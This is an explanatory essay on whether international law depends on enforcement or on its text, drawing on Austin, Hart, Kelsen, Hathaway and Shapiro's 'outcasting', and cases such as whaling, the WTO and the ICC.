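# Does international law depend on its enforcement or on its written text?

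## What does it mean to say that law depends on enforcement?

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. It covers borders, trade, war and the sea, as well as routine matters such as air traffic and the post. States write some of these rules down in treaties, while others grow out of practice and have no official text. No government stands above states to make them follow either kind, so people have long doubted whether international law is really law. This doubt is often expressed as the claim that a treaty is only as real as its enforcement. The claim resurfaced in 2026 in arguments over a possible treaty to limit advanced AI, but it applies equally to treaties on fishing quotas or poison gas.

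### How states bind themselves

A treaty is a written agreement between states that they intend to be binding under international law. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999), states may call a treaty a convention, charter, protocol or agreement without changing its legal force, though they often choose "declaration" when they do not intend to be bound.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for making treaties. Negotiators first settle the text, which at an international conference normally takes a vote of two thirds of the states present. Governments then sign. Where a treaty requires ratification, as large multilateral treaties usually do, signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the formal act by which the state consents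 to be bound. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs.

Even a state that has ratified a treaty owes nothing under it until the treaty enters into force, which is when it starts to bind the states that consented. Many treaties enter into force only after a fixed number of ratifications, and some require that particular kinds of state be among them. States concluded the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, still lacked the consents it needed when the United Nations published its guide in 1999.

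From that moment the parties must perform the treaty in good faith, and they cannot use their domestic law to justify a failure to perform it. The treaty creates no obligations for other states without their consent. A state can also reduce its obligations when it joins by entering a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters particular provisions for that state, if the treaty permits this and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose.

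Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that arise when states behave consistently and regard the behaviour as legally required. Both elements are necessary. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), written by a United Nations body of legal experts, distinguish custom from mere usage or habit. For example, governments almost always roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but this is not custom because nobody thinks the law requires it. The practice must be widespread and consistent, but it need not be old. States do not sign or ratify custom as they do treaties, and a state that dislikes an emerging rule can escape it only by objecting openly and persistently while the rule is forming. A treaty rule can also become custom, and it then binds states that never joined the treaty.

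Inside a country, a majority in parliament can impose a speed limit on everybody and pay police to patrol the roads. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) describes international rules as bargains among sovereign equals. There is no world parliament or world police force. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. For most breaches of most treaties, the consequences depend on what other states choose to do.

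### Three claims in one slogan

People who say that a treaty is only as real as its enforcement may mean any of these:

- An unenforced rule is not law.
- An unenforced rule does not change what states do.
- A treaty without penalties is not worth making.

The claim that law depends on enforcement rests on a definition of law that goes back at least to John Austin, the nineteenth-century English jurist who defined laws as commands backed by threats. A recent essay, *The Enforcement Critique and Its Selective Application to International Law*, responds by applying the same test to the United States, where police since 2021 have cleared about half or fewer of reported major crimes. If laws do not count as law when their enforcers routinely fall short of their goals, the status of American criminal law is also in doubt. This is a fair objection to anyone who requires effective enforcement, but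 a weaker one to a critic who requires only a central enforcer, since the United States plainly has one.

A definition of law cannot settle whether unenforced rules change conduct, because that is a question of cause and effect. A valid law may change nothing, like a forgotten by-law about grazing sheep, while a non-binding declaration can change behaviour when officials start to plan around it.

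Assessing the claim about design requires comparing a treaty with the alternatives states could have agreed to. If a treaty with penalties would have attracted six members and one without them attracts sixty, the weaker treaty may do more good, even if the six would have complied more faithfully with the stronger one. A treaty can also change conduct and still be a bad agreement, for instance if honest parties disarm and a cheat does not. So a person can consistently hold that unenforced treaties are law, that they restrain states somewhat, and that negotiators should nevertheless refuse to sign them.

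### Four things people call enforcement

The word "enforcement" is as ambiguous as the claim that law depends on it. An invented treaty helps to clarify the word. Five states fish the same gulf for cod. They agree that none will land more than 10,000 tonnes a year, that each will publish its landings, and that their ministers will meet every spring. The treaty contains no punishments. One of the five, Arden, has the boats to land 14,000 tonnes and a fishing industry that badly wants to.

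Enforcement can mean a penalty clause, a provision in the treaty's text that prescribes or authorises a punishment for breach. Read this way, the slogan is false. It implies that the gulf treaty, which has no penalty clause, is waste paper, but the treaty has restrained Arden. Belmar, another of the five, buys most of Arden's cod and has let it be known that it will stop buying from anyone who overfishes, so Arden stops at 10,000 tonnes.

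Even when a treaty doesn't say what happens after a breach, the other parties have legal remedies. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach, such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, allows the other parties to suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any other party may suspend its own obligations. Protections for people in humanitarian treaties are exempt, so a state cannot respond to the abuse of its prisoners by dropping its duties to the prisoners it holds. The procedure is slow and might not finish in time to prevent the harm. The complaining state must give notice and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If another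 party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and either side can start formal conciliation only after a further year without one.

Others use "enforcement" to mean punishment in practice, the costs that states have actually imposed on violators. Measuring enforcement in this sense requires counting breaches as well as punishments. Suppose nobody in the gulf is punished for twenty years. Belmar's threat may have deterred breaches so well that Belmar never had to carry it out, or all five states may have overfished every year while nobody cared. A critic who looked only at the lack of punishment could call the treaty unenforced in either case, meaning that it has no penalty clause and that other states have seldom punished breaches of it.

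When Arden's cabinet decides how much cod to land, it weighs the expected punishment, which is the harm it believes it would suffer if it broke the rule, whether or not the text mentions any punishment. If "enforcement" means expected punishment, the claim that law depends on enforcement is worth arguing about. The cabinet's expectation may be wrong, since Belmar may be bluffing or may be angrier than anyone in Arden realises. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also distinguishes a treaty's text from its surroundings, and counts what signatories expect to happen after a violation as part of the surroundings.

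In the loosest sense, enforcement includes any unwelcome consequence of breaking a rule. For Arden, that includes the frosty reception its minister dreads at the spring meeting, newspaper reports of its landings, and the thinning of the stock on which its own boats depend. *The Enforcement Critique* goes partway toward this sense when it lists reputational damage and diplomatic pressure beside economic sanctions as tools of enforcement. Finke assumes that great powers in an AI agreement would face only minor material costs for breaking it and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Such an agreement has enforcement in the loosest sense and hardly any in the stricter ones. If every unwelcome consequence counts, almost anything that stopped Arden at 10,000 tonnes was enforcement, and the slogan that law depends on enforcement becomes nearly true by definition. It is not completely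 true because officials sometimes keep a rule out of habit or a sense of duty, without considering the consequences. In this sense, the slogan cannot help a negotiator decide whether to ask for a penalty clause.

A workable definition between the extremes is that enforcement is any penalty that others impose on a state because it broke a rule, whether by force, sanctions or exclusion. Belmar's boycott qualifies, as would a decision by the other four to overfish in reply to Arden. A shrinking cod stock does not, because nobody imposes it. Damage to Arden's reputation counts only when another government acts on it, for example by refusing Arden a new agreement because Arden broke the last one, rather than merely thinking less of Arden.

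### Compliance is not effect

A state complies with a rule when its conduct matches the rule, but the rule has an effect only when it changes conduct. A state can therefore comply with a rule that has no effect on it. The International Whaling Commission, which has 89 member governments, has kept a ban on commercial whaling for 40 years, and an attempt to open a path back to commercial whaling failed at its meeting in Hobart in early October 2026 (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). Switzerland, a landlocked member, complies fully but would catch no whales even without the ban. Measuring the ban's success by the number of compliant states would still count Switzerland as a success. Norway and Iceland still hunt whales commercially, according to *International Whaling Commission*, a page by the American agency NOAA Fisheries. The ban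 does not bind them, because Norway lodged a formal objection and Iceland a reservation.

Raustiala gives an older example from the same industry. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set the total quota at roughly what whalers wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, except for Soviet catches that the government hid with false figures, but the quotas saved almost no whales. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states fully met many of their environmental obligations because their factories had shut.

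A law can also influence people who break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet they probably drive more slowly than they would without one. Montana provided a rough test in the 1990s, when it replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably. In the first months, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent. Many of the new speeders came from other states, perhaps drawn by the lack of a limit, so part of the increase may not reflect a change in how existing drivers behaved. Still, the increase suggests that the old limit had slowed some of the many drivers who broke it.

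A favourite argument for international law is the American lawyer Louis Henkin's observation that nearly all states keep nearly all of their international obligations nearly all of the time. But Raustiala points out that this would also be true if treaties merely described what states were doing anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who has backed spending cuts attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a rival district that has not cut its support for music. She counts about as few mistakes in one district as in the other and concludes that rehearsals do not make orchestras better, without considering that her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.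 Governments likewise choose what their treaties demand, so researchers have to control for depth, meaning how far a treaty requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. Governments also tend to join treaties they already meant to keep, a distortion called a selection effect.

Compliance still has some value as a measure. Putnam (2019) argues that researchers who drop it altogether have over-corrected and made it harder to see how law affects behaviour. But researchers need to compare a compliance rate with an estimate of what states would have done without the rule. That estimate is always partly guesswork, because nobody can observe, for example, the 1950s without a whaling treaty.

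### Catching a breach is not punishing it

Verification is how parties find out whether others are keeping an agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*, arms control specialists distinguish monitoring, which gathers the data, from verification, which is the political judgement on whether a party is complying. Sanctions are a separate matter. In the gulf, an observer on every boat could establish that Arden landed 14,000 tonnes and the other four states could still have no idea what to do about it. The American strategist Fred Iklé asked in 1961, "after detection—what?" Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called this the fundamental question about compliance with arms control. In a debate over abolishing nuclear weapons, the Carnegie Endowment (2010) argued that even perfect verification would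 leave the problem of deterring and defeating a state that chose to break the ban.

Verification can still deter cheating. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues quote in order to dispute their wider optimism, argued that a high chance of discovery deters a would-be violator whatever the prospect of sanctions, because it reduces the gain from cheating. A secret stockpile, for example, gives its owner an advantage that a known one may not. But part of that lost advantage comes from how rivals act once they find out, and if they act because of the breach, the violator is still partly deterred by expected punishment. The argument is strongest where rivals would only protect themselves and the violator would end up no better off.

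### What would count against the slogan

The strongest evidence against the claim about conduct would be a state giving up something it wanted because of a rule, when it did not expect others to punish a breach. Switzerland's abstention from whaling does not qualify, because Switzerland gave up nothing. Arden's compliance does not qualify either as long as Arden fears Belmar's boycott, however little the treaty's text says about enforcement. A state that stops fishing because fuel has become too expensive has given something up, but not because of the rule.

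Few records show that a state wanted to break a rule, expected no punishment, and obeyed it anyway, because what governments want and expect is documented less often than how much fish they land. The best proof would be something like the minutes of a cabinet meeting at which Arden's fisheries minister asks for 14,000 tonnes, the foreign minister reports that Belmar will do nothing, and the cabinet refuses because of the quota. Evidence that law depends on enforcement would be states that keep a rule while they expect punishment and abandon it once they no longer do, even though the text has not changed. A broken treaty is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the state might have broken the same rule even if the treaty had contained a penalty clause that nobody used.

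## Can a rule be law if nobody enforces it?

In 1832 John Austin turned his lectures at the University of London into a book that tried to distinguish law from everything that resembles it. Most later doubts about the legal standing of treaties repeat some part of his argument, though often not the part his conclusion depended on.

### Austin's argument

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined*, Austin defines a command as a wish expressed by someone able and willing to hurt another person for ignoring it. He calls the threatened hurt a sanction and says that whoever risks it has a duty. A command is a law if it covers a class of acts, so an order that thieves shall hang is a law, but a judge's order to hang one thief is not.

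His case against international law then takes four steps:

1. All law in the proper sense consists of commands, so some definite person or body must have issued it.
2. The law that lawyers study consists of a sovereign's commands to its subjects. A sovereign is a person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys nobody else.
3. States have no sovereign above them, and the nations of the world taken together are too vague a body to command anything.
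4. The rules between states are therefore law "improperly so called".

Austin classes the rules of international law as what he calls positive morality, alongside the code of honour and the dictates of fashion. He still considers them real. *Outcasting*, by the Yale law professors Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), quotes a passage in which he accepts that nations obey them partly for fear of provoking general hostility.

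Austin also thought a law needs very little punishment behind it. The philosopher William Paley had argued that only a "violent" motive creates an obligation, but Austin replied that the smallest chance of the smallest evil is enough. A sovereign who fined smugglers a penny and caught one in ten thousand would still be making law, though not very effective law. In Austin's scheme, international law is disqualified because states have no superior, not because enforcement is weak. Even a treaty with severe penalties, which equal states enforced against one another without fail, would not satisfy him. His argument therefore does not support the claim that a treaty is not law because violators usually go unpunished.

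### Hart on being forced and being obligated

The Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart published the standard reply in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He first showed that Austin's premises fail even for domestic law. As Hathaway and Shapiro recount, domestic courts apply customs that nobody commanded, and legislators pass laws that bind themselves, although nobody can give himself an order. Nor does every country have an unlimited sovereign. The United States Constitution makes some things almost impossible to change, such as each state's equal vote in the Senate, which no amendment can remove without that state's consent. If law required an unlimited sovereign, the United States would have no law.

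Hart's deeper objection is that having an obligation is different from facing likely punishment. In the book's fifth chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a gunman orders a man to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him. We would say that the man was obliged to pay, meaning that he had little choice, but not that he had an obligation to pay. Conversely, a man who dodged military service still had an obligation to report, even if he is certain that nobody will ever find him. If having an obligation just meant facing likely punishment, it would make no sense to say that someone had an obligation and would get away with breaking it, yet people often say this.

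For Hart, an obligation depends on a rule that people accept as a common standard and use to guide their own conduct, criticise others and justify demands. His tenth chapter applies this test to states. Governments cite international rules when they make claims, ask for compensation and admit fault. When they break a rule, they tend to hide the facts or argue about its meaning, and they seldom say that it does not bind them.

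Hart also argued that domestic law relies on organised punishment because individuals are roughly equal in strength, so any of them might profit from violence and the law-abiding majority can safely overpower the few who try. States differ far more in strength, and a coalition that set out to punish a great power might start a catastrophic war. States also have other reasons to hesitate before attacking, since war is public and its outcome is hard to predict. The absence of a world police force may therefore reflect the circumstances of states more than a defect in their rules.

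Lesser (2014), in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*, reads Hart as holding that international law is law but differs from domestic law in important respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* lists him among philosophers who dispute that it is a full legal order. Both descriptions are fair, because Hart thought that states had binding rules but lacked a legislature, courts that could summon everyone, and what he called a rule of recognition, an agreed test for which rules count as law. In his essay *International Law*, Jeremy Waldron finds real insight in Hart's treatment of the missing sanctions but considers his use of the rule of recognition obtuse. Critics have thus attacked Hart's use of that rule harder than his answer to the enforcement objection.

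Acceptance is hard to measure, though. A government may cite a rule against its enemies and ignore it at home. In *Is Coercion Necessary for Law?* (2015), Raponi lessens this problem by also requiring that impartial bodies have recognised authority to interpret the rules in particular cases. Raponi ranks this above enforcement, because somebody has to establish that a breach occurred before anyone can properly punish it.

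### Kelsen and self-help

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen agreed with Austin that law is coercive but did not think it needed a sovereign to enforce it. He defined a sanction as a forcible interference, in response to a violation, with interests that the law normally protects. Prison, for example, interferes with a person's freedom. Between states, according to Raponi, Kelsen counted war, the seizure of property and the refusal to perform treaty obligations as sanctions. A state that used them against a violator was acting for the whole legal order, much as a murdered man's relatives did in societies where vengeance was the lawful response to killing.

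War is no longer a lawful way to punish most breaches of international law, because the United Nations Charter of 1945 bans the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Realists, who hold that states follow only their interests, argue that governments impose sanctions when it suits them and call it law enforcement afterwards. A mixed motive does not make a punishment illegal. But if states punish breaches only when it suits them, enforcement will be patchy and violators can plan around it.

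A more durable part of Kelsen's theory is his claim that a rule is valid only if it belongs to a legal order that is effective on the whole. People need not obey each rule every time, so the law against theft remains law despite thousands of thefts. The tsar's statutes, however, stopped being law once Russians no longer obeyed the government behind them. On this view, a breach of one arms treaty is little evidence that the treaty is invalid, as long as states continue to carry each other's post, respect each other's embassies and generally treat their agreements as binding.

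### Enforcement without police

Hart asks the sceptic to give up the intuition that law needs enforcing, but Hathaway and Shapiro do not. They divide the sceptic's view of law into two claims: most legal rules must have some enforcement behind them, and officials of the legal system must at some point be able to use physical force. They grant the first for the sake of argument and dispute the second.

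Hathaway and Shapiro do not believe that law requires enforcement. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a society of angels that has a legislature and courts but no police, because angels always obey. Hathaway and Shapiro agree with him that the angels have law. But many readers distrust their own intuitions about angels, and some have the opposite intuition, so Hathaway and Shapiro limit their argument to legal systems that have existed.

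Hathaway and Shapiro's main tool is the enforcement chain. "Put money in the parking meter" is a conduct rule. If a driver ignores it, a further rule tells the driver to pay a fine. If the driver ignores that too, rules for other people apply: an employer must deduct the fine from the driver's wages, or the police must tow the car. Hathaway and Shapiro call the rules for violators primary enforcement rules and the rules for everyone else secondary enforcement rules. Every chain ends with someone whom no further rule compels, but a chain can fork, and its branches can have different lengths. For example, there may be a further rule for an employer who refuses to deduct the money but none for police who never tow the car.

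Medieval Iceland had no police, but it backed its legal penalties with harsher ones. Settlers, most of them from Norway, founded a national assembly in 930, which met every June as both legislature and court. An official called the Lawspeaker recited a third of the laws from memory each year. Iceland also had no king, army, public prosecutor or prison, so a victim had to bring his own case. If he won a minor one, the offender owed three marks. An offender who did not pay faced lesser outlawry, which meant confiscation of property and three years' exile, and one who refused to leave became a full outlaw. Anybody could kill a full outlaw, and the man who had won the case had a duty to do so. Anyone who fed or hid him could be outlawed too. An outlaw could earn a pardon by killing three other outlaws.

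Icelanders ran this system until they submitted to Norway in 1262–64. They sometimes feuded instead of going to court, but nobody seriously doubts that they had law. The example shows that law doesn't need officials to enforce it. It is much weaker evidence that law can work without violence, because the final penalty allowed people to kill the offender. The system also worked in a place where few people could survive a winter without their neighbours, and large states seldom depend on one another that much. The medieval Catholic Church was a gentler case. Its courts could forbid believers to talk, eat or do business with an excommunicated person, although from the thirteenth century the Church in some countries handed stubborn offenders to the secular authorities for physical punishment.

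International law is commonly enforced by denying a violator the benefits of cooperation, which Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting. An institution can do this itself, as when the World Health Organization's assembly suspends the vote of a member that has not paid its dues. More often, the institution leaves it to other states.

### How states cast each other out

The simplest kind of outcasting between states is the countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may take to make the violator comply. In 1978 an American airline began flying passengers to London and moving them to a smaller plane for Paris. France said the change of planes violated an air services agreement and sent one flight back to London without letting anyone off. The United States responded by ordering French airlines to file their flight schedules, which suspended some of their rights under the agreement.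 The two governments then agreed to arbitrate, and the United States withdrew the order. The arbitrators accepted that countermeasures must bear some equivalence to the alleged breach. According to Raponi, the state must also be seeking redress, must give notice, and must respect human rights.

Other arrangements differ from this pattern. Hathaway and Shapiro sort them by five questions, each with two possible answers. The table shows the answers for countermeasures and three treaty systems: the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), and the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

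| Question | Countermeasures | WTO | CITES | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must other states act, or may they choose? | May choose | May choose | Must act | Must act |
| Does some body first have to find a breach? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do they withhold the same kind of benefit? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Must the response match the harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who may act? | The injured state | The injured state | All parties | All parties |

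Five questions with two answers each give 32 possible combinations, and Hathaway and Shapiro found real examples of eight. Some of the missing combinations are easy to explain. They found no system that requires retaliation from the injured state alone, presumably because a state that has suffered real harm rarely needs to be ordered to respond. Systems that involve uninjured states nearly always require a ruling first, since otherwise a single accusation could start a conflict among all the states.

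A WTO ruling can matter even though WTO officials do not collect fines or seize ships. Suppose one member imposes a tariff that breaks the trade rules, and an exporter's government complains. A panel hears both sides. If it finds a breach and the offender will not remove the tariff, the WTO can authorise the complainant to raise its own tariffs, up to an approved amount. This procedure slows everyone down. Domestic producers usually welcome protection from imports, so without the delay a government might invent a grievance as an excuse to raise tariffs.

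Member states enforce CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, through customs checks rather than retaliation. If one state lets traders empty its forests of parrots, another can't sensibly respond by killing its own. Customs officers in every member state must instead turn back any listed animal or plant that arrives without the right permit. Traders from states outside the treaty need equivalent papers, so the rules also affect governments that never joined. Officers need no prior ruling because they only have to check whether a shipment has the required papers.

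It is debatable whether turning back a crate of parrots punishes a state for breaking a rule, since the officer is mostly just carrying out the rule. A clearer penalty developed later in practice, when the treaty's governing bodies began recommending that members suspend wildlife trade with a country that had violated the treaty until it complied. Hathaway and Shapiro also classify some other cases generously. They count the North American Free Trade Agreement's investment chapter as outcasting because a government that mistreats foreign investors loses its usual immunity from claims. Under that chapter, the American company Metalclad won $16.6 million from Mexico over a blocked landfill, in what most lawyers would call a lawsuit. Their claim that outcasting is everywhere in international law depends partly on such classifications, although the central examples count as outcasting even on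 a narrower reading.

### Where outcasting fails

Outcasting works only when other states have benefits to withhold from the lawbreaker. Hathaway and Shapiro's example is Burma under its military government, which was already so isolated in 2011 that other states had few benefits left to take away. Outcasting can also destroy the cooperation it is meant to protect, because each act of retaliation suspends some cooperation in order to restore it, and enough of them in a row can end the whole arrangement.

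Enforcement by exclusion also favours the powerful. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over restrictions on internet gambling and got permission to suspend $21 million a year in intellectual property obligations. By 2011 it had not used that permission. The United States supplied 58 per cent of Antigua's imports in 2007, and Antigua also relied on it for regional security. When a small country cuts itself off from a large one, most of the harm falls on the small country. Exclusion works better when many states act together, but they lose more by excluding a large economy than a small one, so they may be least able to exclude the country that most needs restraining.

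Finally, this kind of enforcement is nonviolent. A state can break off diplomatic relations or stop buying a violator's goods without the violator's help, but some penalties only work if the violator complies. Under the main treaty on pollution from ships, for example, port officials must keep a dangerously substandard tanker from sailing. If the captain starts the engines anyway, they have to let the ship leave or use force. Other states face the same choice when a violator has stopped caring about the benefits it has lost.

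### Is every unpleasant consequence legal enforcement?

In *Enforcement and the Concept of Law*, Kleinfeld (2011) accepts that outcasting can be enforcement but argues that Hathaway and Shapiro never say where enforcement ends. President Nixon complied when the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over the Watergate tapes, and Hathaway and Shapiro count the public scorn he would have faced for refusing as part of the order's enforcement. In Kleinfeld's view, unpopularity is not legal enforcement, no matter how much a politician fears it.

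Kleinfeld explains the missing element with a stolen painting. A court orders its return in a country where thieves ignore courts. In one version, the thief's car crashes and throws the painting back into the museum. In another, an eloquent art lover talks him into returning it. The painting is returned both times, but not because of the court's order. Kleinfeld argues that legal enforcement requires a power that the law itself creates. He defines it using Hathaway and Shapiro's own category, saying that the person who imposes the sanction must be acting under a secondary enforcement rule.

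Most of their cases pass this test, including Icelandic outlawry and authorised WTO retaliation. In the invented fishing treaty, Belmar's boycott of Arden's cod fails it because no rule required or specially permitted Belmar to stop buying. The boycott is still enforcement in the broader sense of a harm that others impose for a breach. The difference matters to a lawyer asking whether a legal system has its own means of enforcement, but it matters less to Arden, which loses the same customers either way.

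Kleinfeld's other point is more damaging to anyone who cites *Outcasting* as proof that international law works. Hathaway and Shapiro identify a mechanism but do not show that it gets results, as they recognise when they present their work as a basis for further research. Many sceptics never denied that other states could retaliate, but doubted that it would make much difference. Classifying penalties does not resolve that doubt.

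### Domestic law has gaps too

No legal system enforces all its rules, so Kleinfeld concludes that enforcement can't be strictly necessary to law. He compares law to a democracy or a family, which can be more or less of what it claims to be. He thinks law needs some power to bring about what it requires, a legitimate authority behind it or morally reasonable content, and answers that are more than politics. A legal order can be weak in one of these and remain law, but not if it is too weak in too many. This fits international law better than a simple yes or no, because someone can regard international postal rules as robustly legal and have more doubts about rules whose application looks purely political.

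The closest domestic comparison is with the rules that bind governments. Hathaway and Shapiro report that the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Daryl Levinson argue that nobody can enforce constitutional law against a government, because courts control neither money nor soldiers. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia had no authority to jail missionaries for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. Georgia kept two of them in prison until its governor released them the following January. People then and since have said that Georgia defied the law, which would make no sense if an unenforced ruling were not law.

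Hathaway and Shapiro answer that constitutional law is enforced, though not by police. Congress can impeach a president, voters can remove one, and legislators can cut an agency's budget. That seems right, and international law resembles the law that restrains governments more than it resembles the law against burglary. But a president who defies a court still faces officials who can refuse orders and voters who can choose somebody else. A government that breaks a treaty may face neither, particularly if the breach is popular at home. The comparison is good evidence that unenforced rules can be law, but it does not show that treaties restrain governments as well as constitutions do.

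### What the law itself holds

International law does not make a treaty's validity depend on enforcement. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform treaties in good faith, with no exception for treaties that lack penalties or that other states have broken. Even a material breach leaves a treaty in force unless the other parties use their right under Article 60 to suspend or end it. Hathaway and Shapiro note that a countermeasure is narrower, because it temporarily suspends only the wronged state's own obligations, whereas action under Article 60 can release both sides.

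The International Court of Justice applied these principles to a treaty that both parties had broken in its *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment of 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its share of the work in 1989, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river in 1992. The judges found that both had acted unlawfully, but that their breaches had not ended the treaty, which was still in force between Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited it from Czechoslovakia.

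The court had already faced the harder question of whether a rule is still law when many states break it. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for arming rebels and mining its harbours. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, lost on that point and withdrew from the case. The court had to decide, among other things, whether customary law still prohibited force between states, given how often they had used it since 1945. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the judges held that states need not follow a rule perfectly for it to be law. Conduct that conflicts with an established rule should generally be treated as a breach of it rather than as a sign that a new rule has replaced it. They added that a state confirms the rule when it defends its conduct by invoking an exception, as the United States had done by claiming that it was helping to defend El Salvador.

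The court ordered the United States to pay reparations, but the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply and never paid. A later Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991. The judgment, which contains the clearest statement that a rule remains law after it is broken, is also among the best-known examples of law that went unenforced.

An Austinian can reply that this reasoning is circular. International judges naturally say that international rules bind, just as an expert on duelling would say that a coward had broken the code of honour. That is a fair reply to someone who cites *Nicaragua* as proof that international law is really law. But it does not help a government that wants to stop performing a treaty because others have got away with breaking it. That government is making a claim within the legal system, and the claim fails under that system's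 own rules.

### When disuse ends a rule

Rules sometimes lapse through disuse, but a lack of punishment alone does not end them. The Vienna Convention does not list disuse as a separate ground for ending a treaty. When the International Law Commission drafted the convention in the 1960s, it explained that disuse may be the factual cause of a treaty's end, but the legal basis is the parties' consent to abandon it, which can be inferred from their conduct. A long period without penalties does not show such consent, but the parties behaving as though the treaty no longer existed would be evidence of it.

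Governments do not like to rely on disuse alone to end a treaty. During litigation over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, France argued that the General Act of 1928, a treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, had lost its force through disuse. In 1974 it formally withdrew from the Act anyway. The International Court of Justice ended the case on other grounds without deciding whether the Act was still in force.

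Customary rules lapse more easily because they consist of practice and belief. For a long time most maritime powers accepted that a coastal state's territorial waters reached three nautical miles from shore. During the twentieth century more and more states openly claimed wider waters as a legal right rather than as an exception. Enough other states eventually accepted these claims, and the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea set the limit at twelve miles. Secret violations cannot change a customary rule in this way, however many there are.

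Domestic rules can remain valid even longer without being used. In November 1817 Abraham Thornton, on trial in England for murder a second time after an acquittal, threw down a glove and demanded trial by combat. Nobody had fought one for centuries, but the judges held in April 1818 that he was entitled to it because Parliament had never abolished the procedure. His accuser declined to fight, Thornton went free, and Parliament repealed the rule in 1819. Until Thornton's demand, trial by combat was a dead letter, a rule still formally valid that no longer influenced anyone's conduct. The case shows why a treaty's validity and its usefulness need separate tests.

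### Disabling the enforcer

If a rule's validity is separate from its enforcement, the rule can lose its enforcement and remain valid. The WTO's dispute system requires a ruling before retaliation, so anyone who can block the ruling can block the retaliation. Losing governments have a right to appeal to a standing Appellate Body, and a panel's findings do not take effect while an appeal is pending. Successive American administrations blocked the appointment of new members, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers, and since December 2019 it has had too few members to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stall the dispute indefinitely by appealing. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case that the European Union had brought against its ban on nickel ore exports.

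Other members have partly worked around the gap. In 2020 the European Union, China and several others set up a temporary arbitration system to hear appeals among themselves. In 2021 the European Union also changed its own law so that it could retaliate when an opponent appealed a ruling to the WTO's defunct appeals body. This restores some pressure, but the European Union now decides for itself when the conditions for punishment exist, which removes the feature that made WTO retaliation orderly. The trade rules have not changed, so a government that breaks them is as much in breach as it was in 2018, but it has less reason to expect authorised retaliation.

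The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, has no police and relies on its member states to make arrests. Vladimir Putin was under an arrest warrant from the court when he visited Mongolia, a member state, in September 2024. The Mongolian government received him as a guest instead of arresting him, and the court's judges found that Mongolia had violated its obligations.

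In 2025 the United States, which is not a member, imposed sanctions on individual judges and prosecutors of the court. American sanctions generally freeze assets within American reach and forbid American firms to provide services to the target. Foreign banks often cut ties too, to avoid penalties of their own, so a sanctioned judge can lose access to bank accounts and credit cards. The United States thus used exclusion, the method by which states enforce most international law, against officials of an institution meant to enforce it. The sanctions make those officials' work harder, but they do not release the court's member states from the duty to arrest the people it has charged.

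## Why would a state keep a rule it could break unpunished?

A rule can be law without enforcement, but that does not explain why a government would keep it when it could gain by breaking it. Scholars have offered several explanations. The government may have nothing to gain from breaking the rule. Other states may stop keeping it in return, or may trust the violator less. The government's own courts, officials or voters may object. The government may also follow rules out of habit and a sense of duty. Some of these explanations support critics of unenforced treaties more than they seem to, because they depend on other governments harming the violator's interests.

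### Rules that nobody gains by breaking

Aircraft in distress can call for help on 121.5 megahertz almost anywhere in the world. A government that moved its own pilots to another frequency would save nothing, and rescuers might not hear them. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Each side wants to do what the others are doing, so once they have settled on a rule, nobody gains by breaking it alone.

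States may still disagree about which rule to choose. In 1884 an international conference in Washington recommended Greenwich as the world's prime meridian. France abstained and kept Paris time until 1911, when it adopted Greenwich time but called it Paris time minus nine minutes and 21 seconds. Nobody had punished France for keeping its own time, but using a different standard from other countries was inconvenient.

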